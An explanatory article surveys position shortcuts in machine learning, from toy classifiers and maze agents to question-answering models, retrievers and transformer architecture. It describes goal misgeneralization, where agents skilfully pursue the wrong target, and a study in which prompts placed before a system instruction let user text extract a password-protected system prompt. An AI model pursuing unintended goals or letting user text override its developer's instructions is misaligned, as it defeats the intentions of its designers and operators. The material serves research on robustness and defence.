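# Position Shortcuts: When AI Models Rely on Where Something Appears

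## What a position shortcut is

A position shortcut is a rule that a machine-learning model learns when the right answer keeps appearing in the same place during training. The model responds to the place, so it fails when the right answer appears somewhere else. For example, an agent in a video game may run to where the prize used to be, and a robot arm may reach for where a cup used to stand. Language models that favour one answer slot in a multiple-choice question behave similarly, though the cause may be different.

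### Stars and moons

The clearest example is a toy problem in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*. Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020) trained a small neural network to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. The training set held 4,000 pictures, half stars and half moons, each with one shape on a canvas of 200 by 200 pixels. Every star was in the top right or bottom left quarter of the canvas, and every moon was in the top left or bottom right. The network could therefore classify every training picture by the shape's position alone.

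The network had 100% accuracy in training and easily sorted new pictures with the same arrangement. The researchers then tested it on 2,000 altered pictures in which either shape could appear anywhere, and its accuracy was 51.0%, close to the 50% expected from random guessing. Without this second test, the network would have appeared to recognise stars.

A score of 51% could mean that the network was guessing or that it relied entirely on the quarter, because a star placed at random lands in a "star" quarter half the time. Swapping the places instead of scattering the shapes separates the two explanations. Kayhan and van Gemert (2020) did this with small red and green blocks in *On Translation Invariance in CNNs*. The task was to identify which colour was on the left. In training, pairs with red on the left sat near the top of the image and pairs with green on the left sat near the bottom.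 Guessing would have scored about 50% whether the test images kept this arrangement or reversed it, but one of their networks scored 100% when they kept it and 0.2% when they reversed it.

Kayhan and van Gemert used convolutional networks, which slide the same small filters across the whole image. Geirhos and colleagues had written in a footnote that the design of such networks prevents them from taking the location shortcut, and their own convolutional network scored 100% on both the training pictures and the scattered ones. Kayhan and van Gemert's result shows that the footnote was too strong. The protection depends on how a network handles the edges of the image. A version with different edge handling scored 89.7% whichever way the pairs were arranged.

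Several standard terms describe this failure. The training distribution is the whole pattern from which the training examples come, including its accidents, such as the absence of stars from the top left. An ordinary test set comes from the same distribution, so it has the same accidents. A distribution shift is a change in the pattern between training and later use, and the scattered shapes are a small, deliberate example. A spurious correlation is a regularity in the training data that has no bearing on what makes an answer right and may not hold after a shift. For instance, cows in photographs mostly stand on grass, and some classifiers that label them correctly on grass fail on a cow on a beach. Shortcut learning occurs when a model bases its rule on such a correlation. Geirhos and colleagues define a shortcut as a rule that works on the training data and on ordinary test data but fails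 on data that differ systematically.

Nothing in the stars-and-moons training set indicated that the network should classify by shape. Counting white pixels would also have worked, because the moons were smaller than the stars. (Pictures with shapes of random size would expose a network that counted pixels, but the scattered shapes would not.) People expect a classifier to use shape because people do. The fault is that the designers' examples did not fully specify the rule they wanted. Only a distinguishing case can reveal this, meaning one in which following the position and following the target lead to different behaviour. A relocation test supplies such cases by moving the target while keeping the task and the right answer the same.

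### Bias, shortcut and built-in preference

Position bias is the widest term. It covers any systematic dependence of a model's output on a position that should not matter to the task. Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *On the Position Bias of Large Language Models*, give a formal version for language models. Take a question together with K segments of text, which may be answer options or retrieved documents, and let π be the order in which the segments appear. Write x_π for the resulting prompt, f(x_π) for the model's answer, y* for the correct answer and M for the score. Ideally, for any two orders π and π′,

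average of M(f(x_π), y*) ≈ average of M(f(x_π′), y*).

A model has a position bias when its score varies with the position of the segment that contains the answer. By this measure, the problem has shrunk in leading models. Li and colleagues found little bias in most of their English tests of the largest models and almost none in models that reason at length before answering. The bias was still pronounced in small models and in languages other than English.

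The definition does not specify what causes a position shortcut. *Mechanistic Diagnostics of Spatial Lexical Bias* (2026), a study of models that take images as well as text, moved the correct option through every position and found that models of the LLaVA family always favoured the first position. The accuracy figures alone are not enough to determine whether this position bias came from training on a lopsided set of questions or from the way the models process a list.

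A position shortcut is a position bias that a model learns because position predicted the right answer in training. The model fails when position no longer predicts the answer. The stars-and-moons network is a clear example because the researchers built this pattern into the training data themselves.

A built-in position preference comes from the architecture or from general pretraining, the first stage of training, which precedes any particular task. It can exist even when the task's data contains no coincidence for the model to learn. Yu, Han and Park (2026), in *Is Position Bias in Dense Retrievers Built In—or Learned from Data?*, examined eight language models before training them to find documents that match a query. The encoders, which read a text in both directions, already mildly favoured the beginnings of documents, while the decoders, which read from left to right, favoured the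 ends.

Distinguishing a position shortcut from a built-in preference helps in predicting a model's behavior and repairing it. Someone who knows the training place, the position that the target usually occupied in training, can predict which position a shortcut will favor. If the training data had usually put the target somewhere else, the shortcut should favor that position instead. A built-in preference can't be predicted this way, and an engineer who looks for an unbalanced data set behind it may not find one. A finished model may well have both. Telling them apart requires examining the model before the task training, or training copies of it on data that puts the target in different positions.

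### Acting well towards the wrong place

A classifier that relies on position produces wrong labels. An agent, a system that takes a series of actions, can fail in more complex ways. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, describe agents that keep their skills in a new situation but use them to pursue something other than what their designers rewarded. They call this goal misgeneralization and contrast it with a loss of ability.

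A simple example is a small maze in which the start and the goal always occupy the same two squares during training. When the goal later moves, one agent still navigates the maze well, but it goes to the square where the goal used to be. Another has only memorised a sequence of moves, so it gets stuck when it starts from a different square. Both earn little reward.

To make the difference precise, Langosco and colleagues compare two explanations of a path τ. The agent explanation, with probability p_agt(τ), is that whatever made the path was heading for some square. The device explanation, with probability p_dev(τ), is that the path came from a policy with no aim. Goal misgeneralization occurs when reward in the new situation is low and p_agt(τ) is on average larger than p_dev(τ). In the maze, the probability that an agent made the path was 0.9999 for the path to the old goal square and 0.07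 for the stuck path. The method needs a list of possible goals and their prior probabilities, and the researchers acknowledge that the calculation soon becomes intractable in larger environments.

*Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) gives a looser test that applies to any learning system. The model must do well in training and badly afterwards while visibly keeping its abilities, and its behaviour must be close to optimal for some non-trivial task other than the intended one. It must also have been capable of achieving the intended goal in the new situation, perhaps after a little retuning. Both definitions use "goal" to summarise behaviour, without assuming that the system has a desire or any internal representation of a goal.

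One of Shah and colleagues' examples shows why the distinction matters. An agent in a three-dimensional world had learned to visit coloured spheres in the right order by following an expert partner. When the researchers turned its view upside down, it got stuck near one edge of the map. When they replaced the expert with a partner that always took a wrong order, the agent followed that partner skilfully past every obstacle and collected repeated penalties, scoring worse than if it had done nothing. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) adds that the usual remedies can backfire in such cases, since an agent with a biased aim and a better model of the world plans more competently towards the wrong thing. A correct reward does not prevent the failure either. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) points out that the agent in the game CoinRun received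 reward if and only if it collected the coin, and it still learned to go to the end of the level.

The stars-and-moons network could be called a case of goal misgeneralization, but that term seems to add little to "position shortcut". Shah and colleagues think that spurious correlations in image classification can count as goal misgeneralization. They cite a skin-lesion classifier that was more likely to call a lesion malignant when the photograph contained a ruler, and they suggest reading it as a system with the goal of detecting rulers. By the same reading, the toy network has the goal of reporting quarters. However, a maze agent that still finds its way around walls shows an ability separate from its destination, whereas a classifier only produces a label. Langosco and colleagues similarly note that the two kinds of failure are hard to disentangle in supervised learning, where a model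 learns from labelled examples.

Describing a model as having a goal fits even less well when a language model picks the first answer option somewhat too often. Always picking the first option is trivial, and a model that only leans that way is not close to optimal at it. The description becomes more natural when behaviour spans several turns. Shah and colleagues gave the language model Gopher ten worked arithmetic examples, each with exactly two unknown quantities, in which the model had to ask for the missing values. When given 6 + 2, with nothing missing, it asked what 6 was. The goal "Ask at least one question before answering" describes that behaviour rather well. But a description that fits a model's behaviour is weak evidence about what is happening inside it. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) makes the related point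 that good behaviour becomes a weaker sign of the right objective as systems grow more capable.

### When position is good evidence

Many sensible systems use position. SciPlore Xtract, a program described in *Towards Effective Research-Paper Recommender Systems and User Modeling based on Mind Maps* (2017), finds a research paper's title by looking for the largest type in the upper third of the first page. *Processing the structure of documents* (2022) relies on the observation that header blocks in historical French newspapers occur only at the top of a page, generally in the first four lines. Position is also informative in photographs, where sofas tend to be low and the sky high. *Position, Padding and Predictions* (2021) names semantic segmentation, the labelling of each region of an image by what it shows, as a task where absolute position may be important. Kayhan and van Gemert spent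 most of their paper removing location information from networks, but they say a network should use location where it truly separates the classes.

A model that relies on an object's position is using a shortcut if moving the object would not change the right answer. Sometimes moving it does change the answer, because position is part of the task. A single image can contain both kinds of position cue. In the red-and-green task, left and right defined the classes, so a network had to use them, while height on the canvas was the shortcut.

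In other cases, the answer stays the same when the position changes. A title at the foot of the page is still the title, though SciPlore Xtract's rule would miss it. Few people would call the rule a mistake for that, because papers put their titles at the top for reasons that will still hold next year. In the toy experiment, by contrast, quarter and shape were linked only because of how the researchers generated the pictures. Relying on position becomes an error when the link breaks in situations where the system has to work, and the system still goes by position even though the target is visible.

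Whether a position preference counts as a shortcut therefore depends on how the model will be used, and some cases are unclear. Yu and colleagues compared retrievers trained on evidence at the beginning of documents with retrievers trained on evidence spread evenly through them. On FEVER, a fact-checking benchmark whose evidence mostly appears early, the first group scored higher, by 0.491 to 0.357 on a ranking measure that runs from 0 to 1. On SciFact, where the evidence is more spread out, the evenly trained retrievers scored higher, by 0.393 to 0.351. The preference for early text is useful to someone who will only search documents like FEVER's, but for anyone else it is a weakness that the FEVER score hides.

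"Position" here means a place within an input or a scene, such as a region of an image, a spot on a table, a slot in a list or a passage in a document. It excludes the place the data came from, such as a country or a hospital. Geirhos and colleagues describe a pneumonia classifier that had learned to recognise which hospital an X-ray came from, for example by a metal token on the scan, and combined this with the hospital's pneumonia rate. This shortcut is worrying, but scans from new hospitals exposed it, and moving things around within a scan would be the wrong way to test for it. The cow on the beach is also excluded, because its surroundings changed but its place in the frame need not have.

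### Two open questions

Even within those limits, the cases vary. A game agent that runs past a coin and a language model that leans towards option A both respond to where something is instead of what it is, but these failures may have different causes. Would finding one such failure give a researcher reason to expect another?

Researchers have not settled how to test for position shortcuts in a way that permits comparison, or even which formula to use. Li and colleagues report the position gap, which is the highest accuracy minus the lowest across positions. *Mechanistic Diagnostics of Spatial Lexical Bias* divides the lowest accuracy by the highest so that models with different overall accuracy can be compared. Yu and colleagues use the Position Sensitivity Index (PSI), which is one minus that ratio, and read it alongside average performance because a uniformly bad model also gets a low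 value. If one model scores 90% at its best position and 80% at its worst, and another scores 30% and 20%, both have a position gap of 10 points, but their PSI values are 0.11 and 0.33.

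## How training data teach a model to use position

A model can learn a position shortcut even when every training label is correct and the training procedure works as intended. Question answering is well suited to studying this because researchers can deliberately make position predict the right answer in the training data and measure the effect.

### From coincidence to rule

In extractive question answering, a model reads a question and a passage and marks the words in the passage that answer the question. For each word, it outputs a probability that the answer starts there and another that the answer ends there. Training adjusts the model to reduce a loss, a measure of error. For the start of the answer, the loss on one example is −log p, where p is the probability the model gave to the correct starting word.

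Suppose a passage has 120 words, its first sentence has 20 of them, and the answer is always in that sentence. An untrained model that spreads its probability evenly over the passage assigns the correct word a probability of 1/120, for a loss of about 4.8. If the model instead spreads its probability evenly over the first sentence alone, the correct word gets 1/20 and the loss falls to 3.0, even though the model hasn't used the question. Training makes small adjustments that lower the loss, and moving probability into the first sentence lowers it on every example at once. Learning to match questions to phrases also lowers the loss, but an adjustment that helps with one question may do little for the next.

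The model still learns some reading, because it has to find the right words within the first sentence. But ignoring the second sentence never increases its training loss. A few examples with the answer in the fourth sentence would produce large losses, and training would then weaken the rule of looking only in the first sentence. The rule also doesn't lower the model's score on an ordinary test set with the same pattern.

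In *Look at the First Sentence*, Ko, Lee and colleagues (2020) trained three models only on questions whose answers were in the first sentence of a passage. The questions came from SQuAD, a large collection of questions about short passages, and made up 28,263 of its 87,599 training questions. One of the models was BERT, a widely used language model of the time. When tested on SQuAD's ordinary development questions, it had an F1 score of 37.48%. (F1 measures the overlap between the predicted words and the correct ones.) BERT scored 85.06% when trained on the same number of questions drawn at random, so a shortage of data does not explain the low score. The BERT model trained only on first-sentence answers scored 85.81% when the answer was in the first sentence and 12.12% when it was anywhere else.

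Ko and colleagues then repeated the training with altered passages. Shuffling the sentences, which scattered the answers, brought BERT back to 81.90%. Cutting every training passage down to its first sentence worked nearly as well, at 81.18%, which is more surprising because the answers were still at the start. Presumably the model learns to disregard later sentences only if the training passages contain them. BERT also did poorly when trained only on answers in the second sentence, scoring 43.14% on the same development questions.

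### Why position is easy to learn

In Ko and colleagues' training set, the meaning of the question also predicted the answer, and more precisely than position did. Two terms from *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning* (Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues, 2023) help explain why a model would still rely on position. A feature's predictivity is how reliably it indicates the right label, and its availability is how easily a model can extract it from the input and use it.

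To study the two separately, they generated artificial data with a core feature and a shortcut feature, each a single number z whose sign pointed to one of two classes, y = +1 or y = −1. Predictivity is then

ρ = Pr(y = sign(z)).

They set ρ to 0.9 for the core feature and to 0.9 or lower for the shortcut feature. To vary availability, they multiplied each feature by a scaling factor before mixing the two into an input of 100 numbers. A larger factor makes a feature more prominent but not more informative, so the scaling would not affect an ideal classifier.

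When both features were equally predictive, the neural networks relied more on the prominent one. When the shortcut was prominent enough, they preferred it even though it was less predictive. This happened, for example, when its scaling factor was 64 times as large and its predictivity was 0.85. Deeper networks had a stronger bias, while purely linear models had little. Hermann and colleagues found the same bias with pictures of a circle and a square whose colours indicated the class. A standard image network relied more on the larger shape even when the smaller one was more predictive.

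They didn't test position as the shortcut, but there are good reasons to think it is highly available. Every input has positions, and they look the same whatever the text is about. Language models get information about word order directly, through position encodings or masking that hides later words. In extractive question answering, the output is also a position. To find the evidence for an answer, by contrast, a model has to combine the meaning of the question with the meaning of the passage.

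In *Which Shortcut Solution Do Question Answering Models Prefer to Learn?*, Shinoda, Sugawara and Aizawa (2022) trained BERT and a related model, RoBERTa, on questions that any of three shortcuts could solve. A model could look in the first sentence, look in the sentence that shared the longest run of words with the question, or pick the only name of the right type, such as the only person in the passage for a "who" question. They then tested the models on questions where only one of the three shortcuts worked. Both models did best where only the position shortcut worked, on both data sets and throughout training. They gained most of that ability within the first several hundred training steps.

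Shinoda and colleagues also estimated how hard each shortcut was to learn by counting the bits needed to transmit the answers using a model that learns during the transmission. Fewer bits mean the shortcut is easier to learn. On a data set of Google search questions, BERT needed 6.28 kilobits when the position shortcut was available, compared with 12.24 for word matching and 11.76 for answer type. Position was the easiest shortcut to learn except for RoBERTa on SQuAD, where word matching was slightly easier. The models also used a mix of shortcuts, so saying that BERT uses position is a simplification.

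An easy rule learned early may also make it harder for a model to learn a better one. *Why Machine Reading Comprehension Models Learn Shortcuts?* (2021) reports that models learn to answer questions with shortcut solutions before harder ones, and that a high share of shortcut questions in the training data hinders them from learning more sophisticated reasoning later. One likely reason is that a successful shortcut leaves little training error to reduce.

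### Training the same retriever four ways

Ko and colleagues' models were all built to output positions, which might make them unusually prone to position shortcuts. Yu and colleagues ran a broader experiment on dense retrievers, which don't output positions. A dense retriever turns the query and each document into lists of numbers called embeddings, then ranks the documents by how similar their embeddings are to the query's. A retriever with a position bias ranks a document lower just because of where the relevant passage appears in it.

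Yu and colleagues split English Wikipedia articles into three equal parts and had a language model write queries that could be answered from only one part. They then scored each query with three reranking models, which read a query and a text together and rate the match. They kept a query only if all three models scored the intended part higher than the others by a clear margin. Of about 2.9 million candidates, 481,236 passed. In a separate check, another language model judged that only the intended part contained the answer for 90.4% of these queries.

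From this pool they drew four training sets. In three of them the evidence was always at the beginning, always in the middle, or always at the end, and in the fourth it was spread evenly over all three positions. The first three sets had 40,945 examples each and the fourth had 40,935, all with the same mix of document lengths. The researchers trained eight pretrained models on each set, for a total of 32 runs. The models had between 110 million and 1.1 billion parameters and included encoders and decoders with several ways of representing position. For each model, only the location of the evidence changed between training runs.

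All the runs used a contrastive loss called InfoNCE. For a query q and its correct document d⁺ it is

L = −log [ exp(s(q, d⁺)/τ) / Σ exp(s(q, d)/τ) ],

where s is the similarity of two embeddings, τ is a constant (0.05 here), and the sum runs over d⁺ and the other documents in the same training batch. The loss falls when the query becomes more similar to its own document than to the others. It's easy to see how position could help. A retriever computes a document's embedding without knowing the query, so it has to compress the whole text into one list of numbers. If every training query concerns the opening, an embedding that captures the opening in detail and the rest vaguely will tend to match its own query better. Yu and colleagues propose shortcut learning as the explanation for their results, though they present it as a hypothesis with experimental support and leave a formal analysis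 for later.

All eight models ranked documents best when the evidence appeared in the same part of the document as in their training data, whether that was the beginning, middle or end. The table gives the scores for one of them, Qwen3-0.6B, averaged over three separate draws of the training data. The columns show how many characters into the passage the answer starts. The scores are nDCG@10, which runs from 0 to 1 and is higher when the correct document is nearer the top of the first ten results.

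| Evidence in training | 0–100 | 100–200 | 200–300 | 300–400 | 400–500 | Over 500 | PSI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beginning | 0.688 | 0.645 | 0.574 | 0.514 | 0.475 | 0.399 | 0.42 |
| Middle | 0.549 | 0.649 | 0.717 | 0.703 | 0.636 | 0.514 | 0.28 |
| End | 0.402 | 0.442 | 0.497 | 0.574 | 0.663 | 0.704 | 0.43 |
| Even | 0.615 | 0.642 | 0.659 | 0.667 | 0.672 | 0.630 | 0.09 |

The last column is the Position Sensitivity Index, PSI = 1 − min(s) / max(s), where s is the list of scores across positions. For the model trained on early evidence, PSI is 1 − 0.399/0.688 = 0.42, so the model's score at its worst position was 42% lower than at its best. The index uses only the highest and lowest scores, so it does not reflect performance at the other positions.

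Training on a set with evidence spread evenly across positions reduced PSI by 56 to 87% across the benchmarks. GPT-2-medium had the largest fall, from 0.592 after training on early evidence to 0.080. These percentages compare the even set with whichever lopsided set made the model most sensitive, which gives the largest reduction. Compared with the least harmful lopsided set, the reduction could be much smaller. For Longformer-base it was 39%, from 0.236 after training on middle evidence to 0.143. Still, the even set gave the lowest PSI for every model, with very little loss in average quality. On the benchmark in the table, five of the eight models had their best average score after training on the even set, and the other three were within 0.007 of their best.

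Openings and endings differ in content as well as position. The first part of a Wikipedia article usually defines its subject, so a model trained on openings may have learned to look for definitions. Yu and colleagues tested this by placing the same piece of evidence at the beginning, middle and end of the same document, with the query unchanged. For ModernBERT-base, physical position explained 83 to 92% of the variation in average scores after lopsided training and 0.1% after even training. Moving the evidence changed the score by up to 37.7 points in the first case and 0.7 in the second. For Qwen3-0.6B trained on early evidence, however, the kind of content explained 28% of the variation. Yu and colleagues conclude that physical position is the main driver of the preference but allow that content plays some part.

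Although this training used only English text, Qwen3-0.6B also showed a bias in the expected direction in six other languages. The bias also affected the answers of a larger language model that was given only the top-ranked passage. With the retriever trained on early evidence, the larger model's F1 score was 52.3% for answers in the first 100 characters and 28.9% for those beyond 500. With the evenly trained retriever, the scores were 47.5% and 45.4%.

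### What the models brought with them

The models were already sensitive to position before retrieval training, but the training data set the direction of the bias. Before this training, removing the last third of a document changed Qwen3-0.6B's embedding by 0.102 on average, while removing the first or middle third changed it by about 0.01. After training on data with the evidence early in the document, removing the first third had the largest effect, 0.257, and the effect of removing the last third fell to 0.029. The training seems to have redirected and enlarged an existing sensitivity.

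Some position tendencies survived training. Yu and colleagues moved the relevant passage through ten places in a document and recorded where the document's embedding was most similar to the query's. In five of the eight models, this peak followed the training set. GPT-2-medium's peak stayed at the very end after all three kinds of lopsided training, even when the training evidence was always at the beginning. BERT trained on late evidence peaked near the middle. TinyLlama-NoPE, a model without explicit position encodings, peaked at the beginning after training on the middle. All three models' rankings still followed their training sets. The two measures can disagree because a document's rank also depends on how similar the competing documents are to the query.

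At least for BERT and short documents, the shortcut seems to require both the coincidence in the training data and a way to represent position. When the researchers disabled BERT's position embeddings and repeated the training, the gap between early and late evidence nearly vanished, and the model could still retrieve documents.

A preference that looks built in may have come from data at an earlier stage. *Lost in the Middle* (2025) describes models trained from scratch on memory tasks. Models trained on free recall, which requires long-term memory, remembered items nearly perfectly at every position in the list. Training on a running-span task, which requires short-term memory, produced models that remembered the latest items best. GPT-2 models trained on both tasks remembered the beginning and end of a list better than the middle, a pattern also seen in large language models. Ordinary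 pretraining text may require a similar mix of long-term and short-term memory. If so, the preference is "built-in" only in the sense that it existed before task training began, and a different pretraining corpus might have produced a different preference.

### Retrievers in ordinary use

Common data sets come close to training retrievers only on the openings of documents. News articles put the main facts first, and in MS MARCO, a standard data set for training retrievers, the relevant passages are mostly near the start of the documents. If training data determine the direction of the bias, retrievers in general use should mostly favour beginnings.

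*Position-Aware Heterogeneous Information Retrieval Benchmark* (Zeng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) introduces PosIR, a benchmark for measuring how the position of evidence affects retrieval. It has 310 data sets covering 31 subject areas in ten languages. A language model wrote the English and Chinese queries and located the passage that supported each one, and the researchers kept a query only if deleting that passage made the document less relevant to it. The researchers used machine translation for the other eight languages. PosIR also groups queries by document length, because only long documents have evidence thousands of words in. Without this grouping, a low score for late evidence could just mean that the model handles long documents badly.

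Zeng and colleagues tested ten embedding models. The average PSI was 0.18 for documents of up to 512 tokens (a token is a word or part of a word) and 0.41 for those between about 1,500 and 2,000. Most models did worse as the evidence moved towards the end. The exception was NV-Embed-v2, which did better when the evidence was near the end and had a PSI of 0.81 on the longest documents. However, its average score fell from about 70 out of 100 on short documents to 16 on the longest, and its developers had trained it mainly on short inputs, so its PSI probably reflects more than a preference for endings.

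Position sensitivity was not clearly related to model size, the type of attention, or the method of condensing a text into one embedding. Zeng and colleagues suggest that training data may matter more than these choices. That is consistent with the controlled experiment, but a comparison of ten finished models that differ in many respects can't establish it alone. The PSI values from PosIR also aren't directly comparable with those in the table above, because PosIR divides documents into 20 positions instead of six, and the gap between the best and worst of 20 scores will tend to be wider by chance alone.

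PosIR compares different queries whose evidence lies in different places, so the queries with late evidence may be harder. To control for this, Yu and colleagues tested the same queries after cutting each PosIR document into five pieces and reversing the order of the pieces. For ModernBERT-base trained on early evidence, the score on queries about the front of a document fell from 0.435 to 0.187 when their evidence moved to the back, while the score on queries about the back rose from 0.272 to 0.382 when their evidence moved to the front.

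### Balancing the data

The most direct remedy is to spread the right answers over all positions, so that position no longer predicts them. Researchers who train game agents similarly move the prize in some of the training levels. For retrievers, the even training set worked well but was hard to make. About 70% of the queries that passed the checks concerned the beginning of a document, even though the researchers had requested queries for all three parts. Long documents with evidence in the middle were the scarcest, and their number limited the size of every training set, so each run left more than 400,000 usable examples unused.

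Balancing the training data may also mean putting more than half the answers outside the first sentence. Shinoda and colleagues varied this share in SQuAD training questions and found that BERT scored equally well on answers inside and outside the first sentence when 70% of the training answers were outside it. An even split would still heavily overrepresent the first sentence, because all the other sentences would have to share the remaining half. The full SQuAD training set has about 68% of its answers outside the first sentence, and Ko and colleagues found that BERT trained on all of it scored about equally well on both kinds, with 88.68% for first-sentence answers and 88.61% for the rest.

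Sometimes there are no counterexamples to add. For that case, Ko and colleagues gave the model the position rule for free during training. If p_i is the model's probability that the answer starts at word i, the training loss uses

p̂_i = softmax(log p_i + g · b_i),

where b_i is 1 for words in the first sentence and 0 for all others, and g is a weight. Since the added term already directs probability to the first sentence, the model gains little by learning to do so itself, and its own probabilities can concentrate on what the question asks. At test time, the researchers drop the added term and use p_i alone.

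With g fixed at 1, the method raised BERT's score only from 37.48% to 42.24%. When the model learned g during training, the score rose to 81.64%. A weight of 1 was probably too small, because it makes a first-sentence word only about 2.7 times as likely as before relative to other words, even though every answer is in the first sentence. The learned weight averaged 7.42, which makes such a word nearly 1,700 times as likely. The method requires someone to know the coincidence in advance, and it doesn't always make up for the skewed training data. On a data set of CNN news articles, it raised the score of a BERT model trained on first-sentence answers from 27.99% to 44.50%, while BERT trained on answers in all positions reached 69.94%.

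### When one shortcut replaces another

Both remedies depend on knowing which positions to vary. That is harder when a model has to recognise something as open-ended as who wrote an instruction. A deployed language model usually receives a developer's system prompt followed by a user's text, in one sequence. It is supposed to obey the system prompt and give the user's text less authority. In *The Illusion of Role Separation*, Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2025) asked whether training teaches models to tell these roles apart or to rely on something that merely coincides with the difference.

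The researchers used a strict version of the task, in which the system prompt gives an instruction and everything from the user is data. If the system prompt asks for a question to be classified as fact, opinion or hypothetical, and the user writes "What if humans could live forever?", the right output is "Hypothetical". They trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct on about 2,300 harmless examples of this kind and tested it on hostile ones, such as user messages designed to extract a password-protected system prompt. Because the training examples included no attacks, the model couldn't succeed by learning what attacks look like.

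The trained model resisted many attacks, but it relied partly on the type of task. It tended to obey user requests for a grammar check, which resembled the tasks in its training prompts. Wang and colleagues removed the link between task type and position by adding examples with the system and user texts swapped. Resistance to one family of extraction attacks rose from 33% to 96%.

The repaired model had a position shortcut. In all of its training examples, the key instruction was at the very start of the system prompt. When Wang and colleagues put a few general sentences before it, such as a reminder to be truthful, the model began to follow the user's instructions instead. In one test built around a password check, accuracy dropped from 100% to below 50%. The same sentences did much less harm when placed after the key instruction. To check that distance was responsible rather than the content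 of the sentences, the researchers inserted meaningless filler in one test and changed only the position IDs, the numbers that mark each token's position, in another. Performance declined in both cases as the key instruction moved away from the start.

In Hermann and colleagues' terms, the swapped examples made task type no longer predictive, but nearness to the start remained a highly available alternative. The markers that separate system text from user text were perfectly predictive throughout. Wang and colleagues suspect that pretrained models are very good at identifying the first tokens of a text and have had much less training on role markers.

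Adding training examples with extra sentences before the key instruction also reduced the new shortcut. Wang and colleagues consider this approach endless, because each repair may expose another coincidence that nobody has thought of. They instead make the intended signal easier to use by leaving a gap in the position IDs between the system text and the user text. If the last system token has number k, the first user token has number k + 1 + d, with d set to 256 or 512. The order within each part stays the same. The method still uses position, but the gap always falls at the boundary between the roles, however long the system prompt is.

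In both Llama and a second model, Gemma, models trained with this gap resisted attacks better than the alternatives when extra text came before the key instruction. The method also helped against the earlier reliance on task type, but not consistently. For Llama trained on the original examples, resistance to the same extraction attacks rose from 33% to 62%, still well below the level reached by swapping the texts. Its resistance to another set of attacks fell from 90% to 85%. Accuracy on ordinary password checks stayed within two points of standard training.

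## How architecture favours some positions

A model can favour some positions even when nothing in its training data encourages this. The transformer, the neural-network design used in today's language models, gives some parts of a text more influence on the output than others, even before training, when its weights are still random.

### How influence builds up over layers

A transformer represents each token as a list of numbers and revises these lists in a series of layers. In each layer, a step called attention gives every token a weighted average of information from the tokens available to it. Most language models use causal masking, which makes later tokens unavailable, because they are trained to predict the next token and could otherwise copy it from the input. The first token can therefore influence every token in the text, while the last can influence only itself.

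Take a text of four tokens and an untrained model that spreads its attention evenly over whatever is visible. The model makes its prediction from the fourth token, so what matters is how much of each token ends up there. After one layer, each token has contributed a quarter. In the second layer the fourth token again averages all four, but by now most of them are mixtures. The first token still holds only itself, while the second is one half first token, the third is one third and the fourth is one quarter. The first token's share is now

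¼ × (1 + ½ + ⅓ + ¼) ≈ 0.52,

and the fourth token's share of itself is only ¼ × ¼ ≈ 0.06.

Real transformers also have residual connections, which add a layer's input to its output, so each token keeps part of its previous content. The last two rows of the table are for a model in which half of each token's new content comes from attention and half from the residual connection.

| Share in the fourth token (%) | Token 1 | Token 2 | Token 3 | Token 4 |
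|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention only, 1 layer | 25 | 25 | 25 | 25 |
| Attention only, 2 layers | 52 | 27 | 15 | 6 |
| Attention only, 3 layers | 72 | 20 | 6 | 2 |
| Half residual, 2 layers | 26 | 19 | 16 | 39 |
| Half residual, 3 layers | 38 | 22 | 16 | 24 |

Masking favours the beginning and residual connections favour the end, so the middle gets the least. Chowdhury (2026), in *Lost in the Middle at Birth*, works out the same model for any length and depth. With H layers of attention alone, the influence of a token that lies a fraction x of the way through a long text is proportional to

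(ln 1/x)^(H−1) / (H−1)!

With one layer, this is the same at every position. With two or more, it grows without limit towards the start and falls towards zero at the end. Only the residual connections keep it above zero for the last token.

Chowdhury then gave a 24-layer Qwen2 model random weights and measured how strongly its final output responded to small changes at each of 2,048 positions. The result closely matched the predicted U-shape, and untrained GPT-2 models also showed a U-shape. A pretrained copy of the Qwen2 model kept the broad U-shape but also had sharp spikes at the boundaries between documents. This doesn't prove that the architecture alone preserved the shape, since training on ordinary text may also reward attention to beginnings and endings.

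### Position encodings and two theories

Most models also receive explicit information about position, commonly through rotary position encoding (RoPE). Attention depends on how well a "query" computed from one token matches a "key" computed from another, and RoPE rotates each by an angle proportional to its token's position. If a query and a key initially point in similar directions, the rotation separates them more as the distance between their tokens grows, so nearby tokens get more attention.

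In an untrained model, queries and keys point in random directions, so rotating them, as RoPE does, makes no difference on average. Chowdhury found almost the same influence profile with RoPE as without it. RoPE's preference for recent text therefore seems to appear only after some training, unlike the effects of masking and residual connections.

Wu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *On the Emergence of Position Bias in Transformers*, proved a general version of the attention-only rows in the table. They treat the mask as a network of arrows between tokens and follow every route by which one token's content can reach another. Write P(j) for token j's share in some later token after t layers. As t grows, P(1) approaches 1, while for every other token

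P(j) ≤ C (1 − (j − 1)ε)^t,

where C and ε are constants between 0 and 1. The attention does not have to be even. The proof assumes that the model's weights stay within fixed bounds, which keeps the attention to any visible token from falling to zero. Letting each token see only a fixed number of its predecessors slows the drift towards the first token but doesn't stop it.

Wu and colleagues also analysed encodings that reduce attention with distance. The simplest kind subtracts a penalty m from the attention score for each token of distance. After t layers, the combined effect of the penalty and the mask is that the token about t/(e^m − 1) positions back has the most influence. With m = 0.5, this peak is about 15 tokens back after 10 layers and 37 after 24. The peak therefore moves towards recent text as the penalty increases and towards earlier text as layers are added. RoPE has a similar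 but much weaker effect in their analysis, which assumes that queries and keys roughly align.

The theorem leaves out residual connections and predicts too extreme an effect, since the first token does not dominate in real deep models. It also doesn't predict a U-shape. Wu and colleagues trained small attention-only networks to find a matching item among eight, and deeper networks favoured the beginning more even when the training data had no position bias. They saw a U-shape only when the networks had position encodings and the training data put the matching item first or last.

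Herasimchyk, Labryga and colleagues (2026), in *A Structural Theory of Position Bias in Transformers*, put the residual connections back. They describe layer t by

R_t = (1 − λ_t) I + λ_t A_t,

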